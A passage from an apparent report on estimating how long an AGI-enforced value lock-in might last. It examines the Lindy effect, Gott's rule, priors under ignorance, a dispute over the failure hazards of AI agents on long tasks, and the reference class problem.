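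The mean can be infinite even if nothing lasts forever, because rare lifespans far longer than any observed dominate the average. Ord warns that some cause missing from the model could cut off these extreme lifespans, which would change the mean completely but barely affect the median. He therefore prefers the median or the 90th percentile, and advises caution even with these when the age is already very large.

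### Strengthening and weeding out

Taleb himself explains the effect by saying that some things are antifragile, meaning that shocks and stresses improve them. An institution, for example, might learn from each crisis how to handle the next, so that its own hazard really does fall with age. The same would be true of a regime that deliberately used its time in power to make itself more secure. To learn whether a regime could keep doing so, we would have to study regimes rather than survival curves.

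But the average hazard of a group can fall even if none of its members improves. Suppose 1,000 regimes begin together, half with a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year and half with a constant 0.5% chance. The average hazard starts at 2.75%. After 50 years, about 41 of the fragile regimes and 389 of the robust ones remain, and the average is down to 0.9%. After a century it is 0.55%. The average falls because the fragile regimes tend to collapse sooner, but a historian who saw only the totals might conclude that regimes learn to govern.

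Ord gives books and buildings as examples. A book that has stayed in print for a long time has passed a market test, and an old building's survival shows that its materials are good or that people want to maintain it. Taleb accepts this too, remarking that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead.

Whether weeding out produces a Lindy effect depends on how broadly the group is defined. Taleb holds that the effect applies at every level, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord offers radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. If an atom of an unknown isotope has lasted a long time, the isotope is probably a stable one, so the effect holds across isotopes in general. It doesn't hold among atoms of a single isotope, because their chance of decaying in a given period stays constant.

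### Uncertainty about a constant hazard

The same mathematics works for a single thing, with no group to weed. Suppose a regime has a constant annual hazard k, and all anyone knows is that k lies between 0 and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. For a given k, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−kt). The overall chance is the average of this over all values of k:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

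When Kt is large, e^(−Kt) is close to zero, so S(t) is approximately 1/(Kt). Doubling the age then halves the chance of survival, so the median remaining life equals the present age. A constant hazard, which gives no Lindy effect on its own, here produces the narrow version with α = 1.

If K is 10% a year, the regime has a 10% chance of lasting a century and a 1% chance of lasting a millennium. If the hazard were known to be 5%, the average, those chances would be 0.7% and about 2 in 10 sextillion. The chance of a long lifespan comes almost entirely from the possibility that the hazard is very low.

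This result follows from the prior, because a regime that lasts t years most likely has a hazard of about 1/t or less, and if the hazard k is uniform between 0 and K, the probability that it is below 1/t is 1/(Kt). The exponent α therefore depends on the shape of the prior near zero. If the probability density rises from zero in proportion to k, very low hazards are rarer and α is 2. Nobody has observed enough long-lived regimes to say which shape is right, and a century of survival is little evidence either way.

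Laplace obtained the discrete form of this result in 1814 by imagining an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and the first n balls are all white. The urn may still contain black balls. Laplace treated every mixture as equally likely at the start and updated on each draw. This gives the next ball a 1/(n+2) chance of being black, a formula known as the rule of succession. By the same calculation, the chance that the next m balls are all white is (n+1)/(n+m+1). After 99 white balls, there is a 1 in 101 chance that the next is black and an even chance that the next 100 are all white.

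To apply the rule to regimes, a forecaster has to choose how much time counts as one draw. The choice barely affects the forecast for a 100-year-old regime, which has about a 50% chance of lasting another century with either yearly or daily draws. But a new regime's chance of surviving its first year is 1 in 2 with yearly draws and 1 in 366 with daily draws. Treating every daily chance of collapse between 0 and 1 as equally likely is like choosing a very high K, which has little effect on the forecast only when the regime has already survived a long time.

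Ord shows that the effect can arise even when the hazard rises with age. Suppose the hazard is proportional to a power of age, t^β, and the observer is uncertain only about its scale, again with a uniform prior. Survival then tends to a power law with α = β + 1. If the hazard doubles whenever the age doubles, β is 1 and α is 2, so the mean remaining life equals the present age, as Mandelbrot said, even though the observer knows the thing is wearing out. Each additional year of survival weakens it but also makes it more likely that the thing was very strong to begin with, and the second effect is larger.

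### A random walk towards failure

Ord describes another mechanism, proposed by Taleb. Everything starts with the same robustness, which then follows a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall. A thing ends when its robustness reaches a fixed minimum. Over t years the walk typically moves a distance proportional to √t, so the chance that it has not yet reached the minimum falls as 1/√t. This is a power law with α = 1/2. The chance of survival halves each time the age quadruples, so the median remaining life is three times the present age.

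The bottom row of the table gives a 100-year-old regime a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a million years, which is generous. This result requires that robustness can rise without limit and has no tendency to fall. If robustness drifts downward even slightly, or has a ceiling, the hazard eventually levels off and the chance of survival falls exponentially with time. If it drifts upward, there is some chance that the regime never ends. A forecaster who favors this mechanism would need to know which case applies, and can't work that out from the regime's age alone.

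### Age as evidence

Of these mechanisms, only real strengthening makes an individual thing more secure because time has passed. With weeding out, uncertainty and the random walk, age is evidence of robustness but does not cause it. For example, an isotope with an unknown half-life doesn't change as hours pass without a decay. Ord writes that "the change is in the observer", who now has reason to expect a longer half-life.

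He separates an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifespans, from an epistemic one, which appears in rational estimates. Researchers can refute the empirical effect by counting recorded lifespans, but have to judge the epistemic effect by whether the prior and model behind it are reasonable. The two effects coincide when the distribution of lifespans for a kind of thing is fully known.

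A foreign power might guarantee a shaky government against all threats for 50 years. If governments strengthen with practice, this one may emerge sturdier. But if age matters only as evidence of strength, the 50 years count for very little, because survival is informative only to the extent that something could have ended the regime, and the guarantee would have preserved a weak government as easily as a strong one.

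### Floors and accelerating hazards

Uncertainty about the hazard produces a lasting Lindy effect only if the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a forecaster is sure that some cause nobody can remove keeps the hazard above a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year, but is otherwise as uncertain as before. The next table compares the median remaining life with and without this floor.

| Present age | No floor | Floor of 1 in 10,000 a year |
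|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 years | 98 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 840 years |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 3,750 years |
| 1,000,000 years | 1,000,000 years | 6,900 years |

Data from the first few centuries could not reveal the floor, but after ten thousand years it dominates. The median remaining life then grows more and more slowly and never reaches 7,000 years, so a very old regime behaves much like the radioactive atom.

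A floor matters for lock-in because the claims concern millions of years. Suppose a 100-year-old regime has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years without a floor. If the floor is certain, that chance falls to a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point. If the forecaster is only 99% sure of the floor, the power law still holds in the remaining 1% of cases, and the chance is about 1 in a million. To argue that very long lock-in is essentially impossible, one therefore has to establish a floor beyond serious doubt. But uncertainty about the floor isn't enough to show that such lock-in is likely, since it yields only small probabilities here.

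The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, even when its scale is uncertain. Suppose the hazard doubles every ten years. If we average over a uniform prior for the scale, as before, the probability of survival eventually halves every ten years. The median remaining life then stops growing and settles at the doubling time. Ord suggests that human lifespans aren't Lindy because our hazard rises exponentially in later life.

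### Perishable and non-perishable things

In *Antifragile*, Taleb says that each day a non-perishable thing survives may add to its remaining life expectancy, whereas perishable things, whose lifespans have a natural upper bound, lose some each day. He suggests that non-perishable things have an informational component, like the text of a book or the design of a technology.

Ord finds counterexamples to both parts. Individual animals and plants are perishable, but in many species, including many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses, the hazard falls over much of the lifespan. These species produce huge numbers of young and leave them largely to fend for themselves. Most die early, and those that survive have better prospects than they had at birth. Ageing may eventually raise the hazard, but for a long stretch the survivors are Lindy. Humans carry information in a genetic code that helps their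 bodies repair themselves, yet they aren't Lindy. Some buildings are Lindy, though buildings seem no more informational than people.

Even for humans, the risk of death may not keep rising with age. Taleb mentions a dispute over whether the hazard becomes constant after 100, so that people have about two years left on average whether they are 100 or 120.

The Lindy effect can also fail for things with no obvious upper limit on their lifespan. Species have no natural age of death, but *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* reports that most orders of fossil mammals, including the one containing deer, pigs and camels, show a roughly constant risk of extinction. It connects this with Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which each species competes with others that are also adapting, and new rivals replace any it defeats. A species may therefore keep improving without getting safer.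 By analogy, a state could learn from every crisis and still face the same hazard as before if its rivals learn too.

People used to object that newspapers and landline telephones were old and plainly dying. Taleb replies that such counterexamples miss the point of probability, because life expectancy is an average, and nobody would apply the average for 40-year-old men to one who has cancer. This is a good answer to a single case, but not to a whole group in which older members fare no better or worse. And if a diagnosis overrides the average, the forecaster should look for one first and use age only when there is nothing better.

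Ord instead looks at the hazard and at what people know about it. A thing can wear out and still be Lindy if its hazard rises slowly and from an unknown level. It isn't Lindy if the hazard rises exponentially, or if it is constant and already known. Being made of information doesn't determine which of these cases applies.

### The dispute over AI agents

Even with thousands of observations, it is hard to tell whether survivors have become stronger or the weaker ones have just failed earlier, as a recent argument about AI systems shows. METR, which measures AI capabilities, gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared their success rates with the time humans needed for each task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. The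 agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square its probability of success.

The constant-hazard model implies that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, those tasks were about a quarter as long (15 minutes against 59). The constant-hazard model fitted humans less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours if their hazard were constant, but their actual rate was over 20%.

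After Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found k below 1 for every AI model, Ord accepted that the agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. But he had already given a reason for doubt in a footnote to his original paper. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, in which case the long tasks that agents complete will tend to be the ones that are easier per minute, and the pooled curve will show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task.

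Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem cannot be solved with such data, however many tasks there are. Any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less is also an average of constant-hazard curves, and so is the curve METR fits, provided it is not too steep. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had k = 0.53, lower than most of the values that had persuaded Ord. Even a hazard that rises during each task could produce the same pooled curve.

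Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes as the work goes on. If the hazard is constant, a model is exactly as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as at a two-hour task once. If the hazard falls over time, the two short attempts are riskier, because each includes a dangerous first stretch, and if it rises, they are safer. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of repeated runs and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. The results for all five of the most capable models in the older data release pointed to a rising one.

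The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the case that a fall is unproven. The evidence for a rise depends on the assumptions that repeated runs are independent and that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models show a rising hazard when Zhao pools all tasks. None shows it in either group when he separates tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times. Long tasks may also be harder per minute from the start, which would look the same as errors piling up during the work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

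Historians can't rerun a state's founding under the same conditions, so even if older states are overthrown at a lower rate, that would not by itself show that any of them had become harder to overthrow.

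## Estimating the lifespan of something that has not begun

Rules that estimate remaining lifespan from current age don't work for a future lock-in, because its age is zero. Gott's rule gives something of age A a chance of A/(A + t) of lasting another t years, so when A is zero, the chance of lasting any length of time is zero. The narrow Lindy effect sets remaining life equal to present age, so it also gives zero. The Pareto curve avoids this by assuming a minimum lifespan, but the estimate then depends heavily on that minimum. With α = 1, a new regime has a 1 in 365 million chance of lasting a million years if the minimum is a day, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is a century.

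The rule does little better with very young things. In *Against the Copernicans*, a July 2007 blog post on Gott's rule, the philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out that the iPhone was about three weeks old. The rule therefore gave it an even chance of lasting more than another three weeks, and Weatherson offered to bet that it would. Apple still sells iPhones, though the rule gave that only about a 0.3% chance. One product can't refute a probabilistic forecast, but few people in 2007 would have bet against Weatherson.

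### Borrowing an age from something older

A forecaster could instead use the age of something existing that the lock-in would continue. The next table applies Gott's rule to some candidates.

| Borrowed age | Years | Chance of lasting another million years |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation, from the first written records | 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| The US Constitution | 237 | 1 in 4,200 |
| The US constitutional ban on slavery | 161 | 1 in 6,200 |
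| A young AI company | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

Civilisation has survived for 5,000 years while its rulers and values kept changing, so its age is evidence of how long something that allows such changes can last. Using that age to estimate the lifespan of a lock-in assumes that a lock-in would last as long as civilisation does. At most, the age of civilisation suggests an upper limit, and only if an institution run by AI could not outlive the civilisation around it.

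Estimating a lock-in's lifespan from the age of present values assumes that the lock-in would preserve values that powerful actors already hold. If its founders chose values that hardly anyone holds today, the age used in the estimate would again be close to zero.

Estimating how much longer an institution will last from its age assumes that whatever has sustained it will continue to do so. The US Constitution has relied on courts, elections and generations of officials who could reinterpret it. A regime that handed its enforcement to an AGI would keep the text but replace most of what has sustained it.

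Monton and Kierland discuss Gott's remark that the pyramids, by far the oldest of the Seven Wonders of the World standing when the list appeared, are the only ones that survive today. They suspect that this persuades readers because readers are looking for an explanation. Long survival suggests sturdy construction, which makes further survival likely. This differs from Gott's argument, which doesn't involve any explanation. If survival is explained this way, a long past is evidence about the future only if the feature that explains it is still there. Gott advises travellers to choose ships that have completed many voyages, but this would be poor advice if the owner had just replaced the hull.

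Gott's rule also has trouble with lock-ins because they combine things of different ages. Consider a 100-year-old state that enforces a 2,000-year-old creed. The state and the creed have existed together for 100 years, so Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that the state lasts another century and the same chance that both do. These chances can be equal only if the creed is certain to last as long as the state does, yet states have often changed their religion. Weatherson derives this result for two plays that opened at different times and calls it absurd.

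A reader commented on the post that the formula applies to each play but not to the pair, because the pair can't have the same prior as each play. If the state's survival is independent of the creed's, for example, the chance that both last a century is 95% times 50%, or about 48%. This removes the contradiction, but the forecaster must then decide what counts as a single thing and what as a combination, and a constitution with an AGI to enforce it could be either.

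### Founders are not random observers

The regime's founders can't solve the problem by waiting a few years until it has an age. They are there to see it begin, which is the same reason Gott warned wedding guests not to use his rule.

Monton and Kierland use their park of geysers to show that observing a special moment is not in itself the problem. A ranger might take a tourist to see a geyser during the one burst in which it shoots purple liquid. If the tourist has no idea whether this burst comes early or late in an eruption, the geyser's age is as informative as it would be at any other moment.

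The problem arises when the timing of the observation is special. In another version, the tourist knows that all eruptions last either an hour or many years, and arrives on a tour bus that brings visitors to watch one start. The bus leaves a few minutes later. The tourist would have seen the same few minutes in either case, so the fact that the eruption began only minutes ago is no evidence that eruptions are short.

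The founders of a lock-in are in nearly the same position as the visitors on the bus. They have watched the regime since it began, so after ten years its age reflects only how long they have been watching. But the visitors knew the eruption would last at least a few minutes, whereas the regime could have collapsed during those ten years. Its survival therefore rules out a lifespan of less than ten years, but its youth is not a reason to expect a short one.

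The founders should therefore update their prior by removing the lifespans that are now impossible and keeping the relative probabilities of the others, as Caves recommends. They should not also reweight by 1/T, the step that turns a 1/T prior into Gott's rule. Monton and Kierland defended that step by saying the prior might describe only things already in progress, but the founders formed theirs before the regime existed.

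People deciding whether to create a regime always have to forecast its lifespan before it begins. They therefore have a weaker claim to be random observers than someone born at an arbitrary point in a million-year regime would.

### Different ways of knowing nothing

Before a lock-in begins, the forecast of its lifespan is just the prior. Someone who knows almost nothing about how long it would last might treat every order of magnitude from one year to a trillion years as equally likely. Six of these twelve orders of magnitude lie above a million years, so the chance of lasting longer than that is 50%. If the upper limit is a billion years, three of nine lie above a million, and the chance is 33%.

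Another forecaster with no more information might assume that the regime has a constant hazard and treat every value from 0 to 1 a year as equally likely. The chance of lasting t years is then about 1/t, as with the uniform prior discussed earlier, so the chance of lasting a million years is about one in a million.

The next table shows the chance that the regime's total lifespan exceeds a million years, first at its founding and then after it has survived for some time.

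| Starting point | At the founding | After 10 years | After 1,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over orders of magnitude, up to a trillion years | 50% | 55% | 67% | 86% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, up to a billion years | 33% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Even over annual hazards from 0 to 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Gott's rule | no usable answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

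After ten years, the top-row and bottom-row forecasts differ by a factor of more than 50,000. Gott's rule matches the even prior on hazards almost exactly, because both imply that the chance of survival falls as 1/t. A founder who claims complete ignorance and then applies Gott's rule at year ten therefore reasons as if the regime had started with a one in a million chance.

The gap also closes slowly. Even after 100,000 years, twenty times the length of recorded history, one forecaster gives 86% and the other 10%.

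John Norton's *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) shows how evidence can fail to correct an arbitrary prior. Suppose a physical parameter could take any of a long list of values, and someone with no information assigns probabilities of 0.00095 to the 135th value and 0.00005 to the 136th. Experiments then exclude every value except these two. The person is now 95% sure of the 135th, only because of the ratio they made up at the start. Evidence that only excludes possibilities leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged. When the prior is over lifespans, a regime's survival is evidence of this kind, because it only excludes lifespans shorter than the regime's current age.

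### The principle of indifference

Each of these priors follows the principle of indifference, which holds that two possibilities should get equal support if the evidence bears equally on them. Norton considers the principle so weak that it is almost a truism. But it can give conflicting results when applied to different descriptions of the same possibilities.

A regime with a constant hazard of between 0.5 and 1 a year lasts one to two years on average. Treating every hazard from 0 to 1 as equally likely therefore puts half the probability on average lifespans of one to two years and half on all longer ones. Treating every lifespan from zero to a trillion years as equally likely instead gives a 99.9999% chance that the regime lasts more than a million years, because nearly all of that range lies above a million.

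Switching between lifespans and hazards doesn't have to change the estimate so much. If a forecaster treats every order of magnitude of the hazard as equally likely, from 1 in a trillion a year up to 1 a year, the chance of lasting a million years is 48%, close to the 50% from doing the same with lifespans. It matters much more whether the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over a quantity or over its order of magnitude.

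Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Evidence that has no bearing on a claim can't favour the claim over its negation. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so a small probability for one possibility always means a large one for the alternatives. This leads to what he calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy, in which people assign a little probability to each of many possibilities they know nothing about, add up a large group of them, and treat the total as strong evidence. In the lock-in example, raising the upper limit from a trillion years to 10^100 years raises the chance of exceeding a million years from 50% to 94%, without any new evidence about regimes.

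Norton proposes giving the same neutral value, which is not a probability, to every claim that the evidence leaves open. "The lock-in lasts more than a million years" would then get the same value as "it lasts less than a million years" and "it lasts more than a billion". He acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out a complete logic for combining neutral values with ordinary evidence for and against a claim.

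A neutral value may describe ignorance accurately, but people who have to decide whether to allow a lock-in can't use one to weigh its harms. Monton and Kierland say that Sober's similar refusal to forecast isn't irrational but seems hard to maintain in practice. A common compromise is to use several priors and report the range of results. Norton rejects this too, because each prior is still a probability distribution and has the same defect. For reporting results, a range still seems better than the answer from one prior, since anyone who reads that the answer lies between one in a million and 50% knows not to rely on either figure.

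Astronomers have faced the same choice in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which has no known cases to count. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, study how long detectable signs of alien technology, such as radio transmissions, might last. Earlier work often used a prior that gave equal probability to each order of magnitude, though another group derived a different "uninformative" prior from an exponential distribution. Balbi and Grimaldi let the probability density fall as a power of the lifespan L, between limits of one year and a billion years.

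| Density proportional to | Chance of exceeding a million years | 95% of lifespans are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 33% | 350 million years |
| 1/L² | 1 in a million | 20 years |
| 1/L³ | 1 in a trillion | 4.5 years |

They consider the steeper curves because long-lasting transmissions need more energy and so are probably rarer. This claim about causes doesn't determine the exponent, but it gives a reason to move away from 1/L that reflecting on our ignorance could not.

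### Priors with an infinite total

These examples need limits because the 1/T prior, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, otherwise has an infinite total. Monton and Kierland accept Gott's reply that the total becomes finite after an observation. They add that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed probability axioms that can handle such priors, but note that some philosophers of science still object.

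This defence fails for a lock-in. Before it begins, there is no observation to make the total finite. Afterwards, the founders should only rule out lifespans shorter than the lock-in's current age, and the rest of the 1/T prior still has an infinite total. It puts a finite weight before any date they choose, however late, and an infinite weight after it. Norton reaches the same result by requiring that the forecast, once the age is observed, not depend on whether time is measured in days or years. He finds that all the support then moves to arbitrarily late dates.

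A prior proportional to 1/T², which Caves showed is necessary for Gott's rule, has the reverse problem. It puts infinite weight on lifespans near zero, so without a minimum lifespan it implies that a new regime ends at once. With a minimum of one year, it gives the regime a one in a million chance of lasting a million years. Both priors keep their form when the unit of time changes, so a forecaster can't choose between them on the basis of scale invariance alone.

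A billion years is roughly how long astronomers expect Earth to stay habitable as the Sun brightens, so it is a natural limit for a regime that never leaves Earth. To last a trillion years, the regime would have to spread to other stars. The choice between 33% and 50% therefore depends partly on a forecast about space settlement.

### Calendar years, generations or steps of thought

The priors above measure time in years, but one could also count births, generations or computations. *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002), a chapter on reasoning about humanity's future, applies Gott's rule to births. About 60 billion people had been born when it was written, so the rule gives a 95% chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will be born. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and humanity would have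 a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years.

Applied to years, Gott's rule gives humanity a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. At 150 million births a year, that would mean another 765 billion births, and the same rule applied to births gives only a 7% chance of reaching that number. Bostrom thinks Gott's version of the argument fails because it leaves out everything else people know about their prospects.

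When human spaceflight was 32 years old, Gott estimated that it would continue for between 10 months and 1,248 years. He meant the upper figure to include only years in which people fly in space, so a five-century pause would not count towards it.

The choice of unit matters in forecasts of AGI too. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats each period without AGI as a failed trial. With calendar years as trials, its central estimate was a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researcher-years or the computing power used to develop AI instead could multiply that estimate by two to four.

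Machine thought makes the choice between counting calendar time and counting steps of thought more important for lock-in. Thinking a thousand times faster than humans doesn't change the result of Gott's rule if the speed is constant, because it multiplies the past and the future equally, but growth in the amount of thinking does. If a regime's AI systems do twice as much thinking each year as in the year before, the eleventh year contains as much thought as the first ten combined. A ten-year-old regime then has an even chance of ending within about a year if the forecaster counts steps of thought, and within ten years if the forecaster counts calendar time.

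The choice of unit also affects the priors with limits, even without growth. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to a trillion units. The lifespan then has a 50% chance of exceeding a million years if the unit is a year, a 62% chance if it is a human generation of 30 years, and no chance if it is a second, because a trillion seconds is only about 32,000 years. The 1/T prior is supposed to favour no unit, but this holds only if the forecaster also converts the limits, which requires first knowing what they should be in some unit.

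Norton thinks it is virtually impossible to know which clock is right for questions about how observers are distributed over the history of the universe. We can say a little more about a regime, because the right clock depends on what might end it. The risk from asteroids builds up over calendar years, and the risk of a succession crisis builds up over generations of rulers. If value drift comes from small errors in an AI system's reasoning, it might accumulate with every step of reasoning, so a regime whose AI systems did a million times as much reasoning would have a million times as many chances to drift.

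### Whether no time scale is known

Despite these problems, a prior that is even over orders of magnitude may be the least bad choice for someone who has no idea of the time scale. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that it is the only prior whose predictions don't depend on the date of the observation or the unit of time. It is also less sensitive to the limits chosen than a prior that is even over hazard rates. Moving the upper limit from a billion to a trillion years raised the chance of exceeding a million years from 33% to 50%. With the prior on hazard rates, lowering the maximum from 1 a year to 1 a generation makes a million-year lifespan 30 times as likely.

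This defence applies only when the time scale is unknown. Norton gives the example of an oak tree, which lives 400 to 500 years on average. Anyone who knows this would make quite different forecasts for a tree that is 100 days old and one that is 100 years old. Monton and Kierland themselves call Jaynes's argument a beautiful result that typically can't be applied in practice.

Caves shows how easy it is to overlook a time scale. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team, had not won the World Series for 99 years, so Gott's rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99. But a team's players, managers and owners all change much faster than that. Giving each of the 30 clubs an equal chance every year, Caves calculated a 3.5% chance of another 99-year wait, and the Cubs won in 2016. He didn't think this method was correct either, only that it was reasonable and gave a very different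 answer.

Many known time scales could affect how long a lock-in lasts. Human rulers die within decades, and computer hardware wears out within years or decades. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, which limits how quickly one part of a very large regime could correct another. Earth will probably remain habitable for about a billion years. People disagree about which of these would still matter after AGI. For example, the death of rulers sets a time scale of decades if human successors can change the constitution, but may not matter if they can't.

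This ignorance differs from that of a tourist looking at an unfamiliar geyser. Another reader of Weatherson's post, Brett Bellmore, argued that people have an enormous amount of relevant information about the human race, and that not knowing how to do the calculation doesn't justify reasoning as if they had none.

The founders of a lock-in would have more information than anyone about how long it might last. Bostrom imagines a member of a group that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has already loaded the explosives into a truck. This person shouldn't use the monument's age to estimate whether it will last another year. The founders would likewise know who can alter the stored copies of the AGI and who can switch it off. An even prior over twelve orders of magnitude leaves out this information.

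## The reference class problem

Founders who know something about their regime could estimate its lifespan by looking at how long similar things lasted before they ended. Those similar things form a reference class. But everything belongs to many reference classes, and different classes often lead to different estimates.

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn asks how likely it is that Flint, a neighbour's dachshund, will live to twelve. Suppose 60% of small dogs live that long but only 40% of boarhounds do. A dachshund is both, and nobody has figures for dachshunds. Flint's chance is then 60% or 40%, depending on which group we use.

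A lock-in fits even more groups. In MacAskill's picture, an AGI enforces a constitution, and the regime keeps copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Such a lock-in is a state, since it governs people, and it resembles a religion, since it passes a fixed doctrine to later generations. It is also a constitution, software and a stored file. Two people are unlikely to estimate similar lifespans for it if one thinks of it as a state and worries about coups and invasions, and the other thinks of it as a file and worries about failing disks.

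### What "no reference class" can mean

People who say that lock-in has no reference class sometimes mean that no past case has the feature that matters most. For example, a lock-in might last because its enforcers never die or change their minds. Dynasties were all run by mortal officials, so adding more of them to the sample wouldn't help estimate how long such a lock-in would last.

Others who call a value lock-in unprecedented mean that relevant cases exist but are too few. A historian might decide that six past theocracies are similar enough to count. If three of them lasted for 500 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such theocracies that last that long runs from 12% to 88%, which rules out very little.

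The phrase can also mean that too many classes fit and they give different estimates, as with Flint. The forecaster then has plenty of data but no reason to prefer one set to another.

Merging similar classes helps when there are too few cases, but if no case in those classes has the decisive feature, merging only adds more irrelevant cases.

### The narrowest class

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any individual has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, and they support opposite conclusions about whether an English person with tuberculosis should live there.

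The usual answer comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If there are good figures for both dogs and dachshunds, Flint's owner should use the dachshund figures. A narrower class uses more of the available information but has fewer members, and a class of dogs exactly like Flint would contain only Flint.

This advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither is narrower. Reichenbach thought we should then withhold judgement until we have figures for the overlap. Thorn thinks it is reasonable to put Flint's chance between 40% and 60%. That seems fair for dogs, but the rate in the overlap can also fall outside the range set by the two classes. Two drugs might each cure half the patients who take them, and together cure nobody. A constitution enforced by software might outlast both ordinary constitutions and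 ordinary software if each part makes up for the other's weakness. It might also fail sooner than either if a fault in one part would bring down both.

Sometimes the counts behind a set of rates contain information that the rates alone don't. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on everyone there, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert treat these as competing estimates with no basis for choosing between them, but the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one of the payers must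 be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both.

Reichenbach's advice also goes wrong if one chooses the class by its outcome. Thorn describes a class consisting of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds and has excellent statistics, but it is useless for predicting how long Flint will live. Lists of regimes that claimed to be permanent can have a milder form of this fault. The best-known examples are famous because they failed, and a regime that made the same claim and still exists may be left off the list.

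Another difficulty is that the narrowest class always contains only the case in question. Either 0% or 100% of that class lasts a million years, but nobody knows which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed that a narrower class should replace a broader one only if its figures conflict with the broader one's. Suppose 25% of Californians have a degree, and the share among southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%. Kyburg would use 25% for a southern Californian.

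Nobody has survival figures for AGI-based institutions, so the possible range for them is 0% to 100%, which can't conflict with any figure for ordinary states. Kyburg's rule would therefore apply the figures for ordinary states to a lock-in, however good the reasons for thinking that an AGI-based institution would be different. Those reasons are causal, and neither Reichenbach's rule nor Kyburg's takes them into account unless they show up in the statistics. Thorn argues on other grounds that Kyburg's rule allows inferences it should block.

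### Whether another view of probability helps

The reference class problem affects the view that a probability is a frequency in some class, and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects the main alternatives. The classical view counts equally possible cases, so its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. That is why an even spread over hazards and an even spread over lifespans gave opposite forecasts for a lock-in. On the logical view, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, and one still has to choose the evidence. On the propensity view, it measures the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and one can describe the same set-up in more or less detail.

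Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence. If they require only that these degrees be consistent with each other, they avoid the reference class problem, because they don't say what the confidence should depend on. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, since they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. If subjectivists add that confidence should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who treats a probability about a patient as a degree of confidence still has to decide which objective considerations should inform it.

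Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what Flint's probability of reaching twelve is. Hájek answers that Flint doesn't have a probability on its own, only probabilities given some condition. The probability can be 60% given that Flint is a small dog and 40% given that Flint is a boarhound, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. The epistemological problem, which Hájek concedes remains, is which of these numbers someone should use when, say, deciding whether to insure the dog.

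A lock-in could likewise have one probability of lasting a thousand years given that it is a state and another given that it is a stored file, and both could be correct. A government deciding whether to permit the lock-in would still not know which probability to use. The hyper-informed observer in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't solve this problem, because the observer's prediction may depend on which civilisations count as similar to ours.

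### When thousands of outcomes are known

Hospitals and insurers face this problem with every patient and customer, but they still make useful forecasts. Roth and Tolbert explain how this is possible. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted within 12 weeks. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but they often disagree about individuals.

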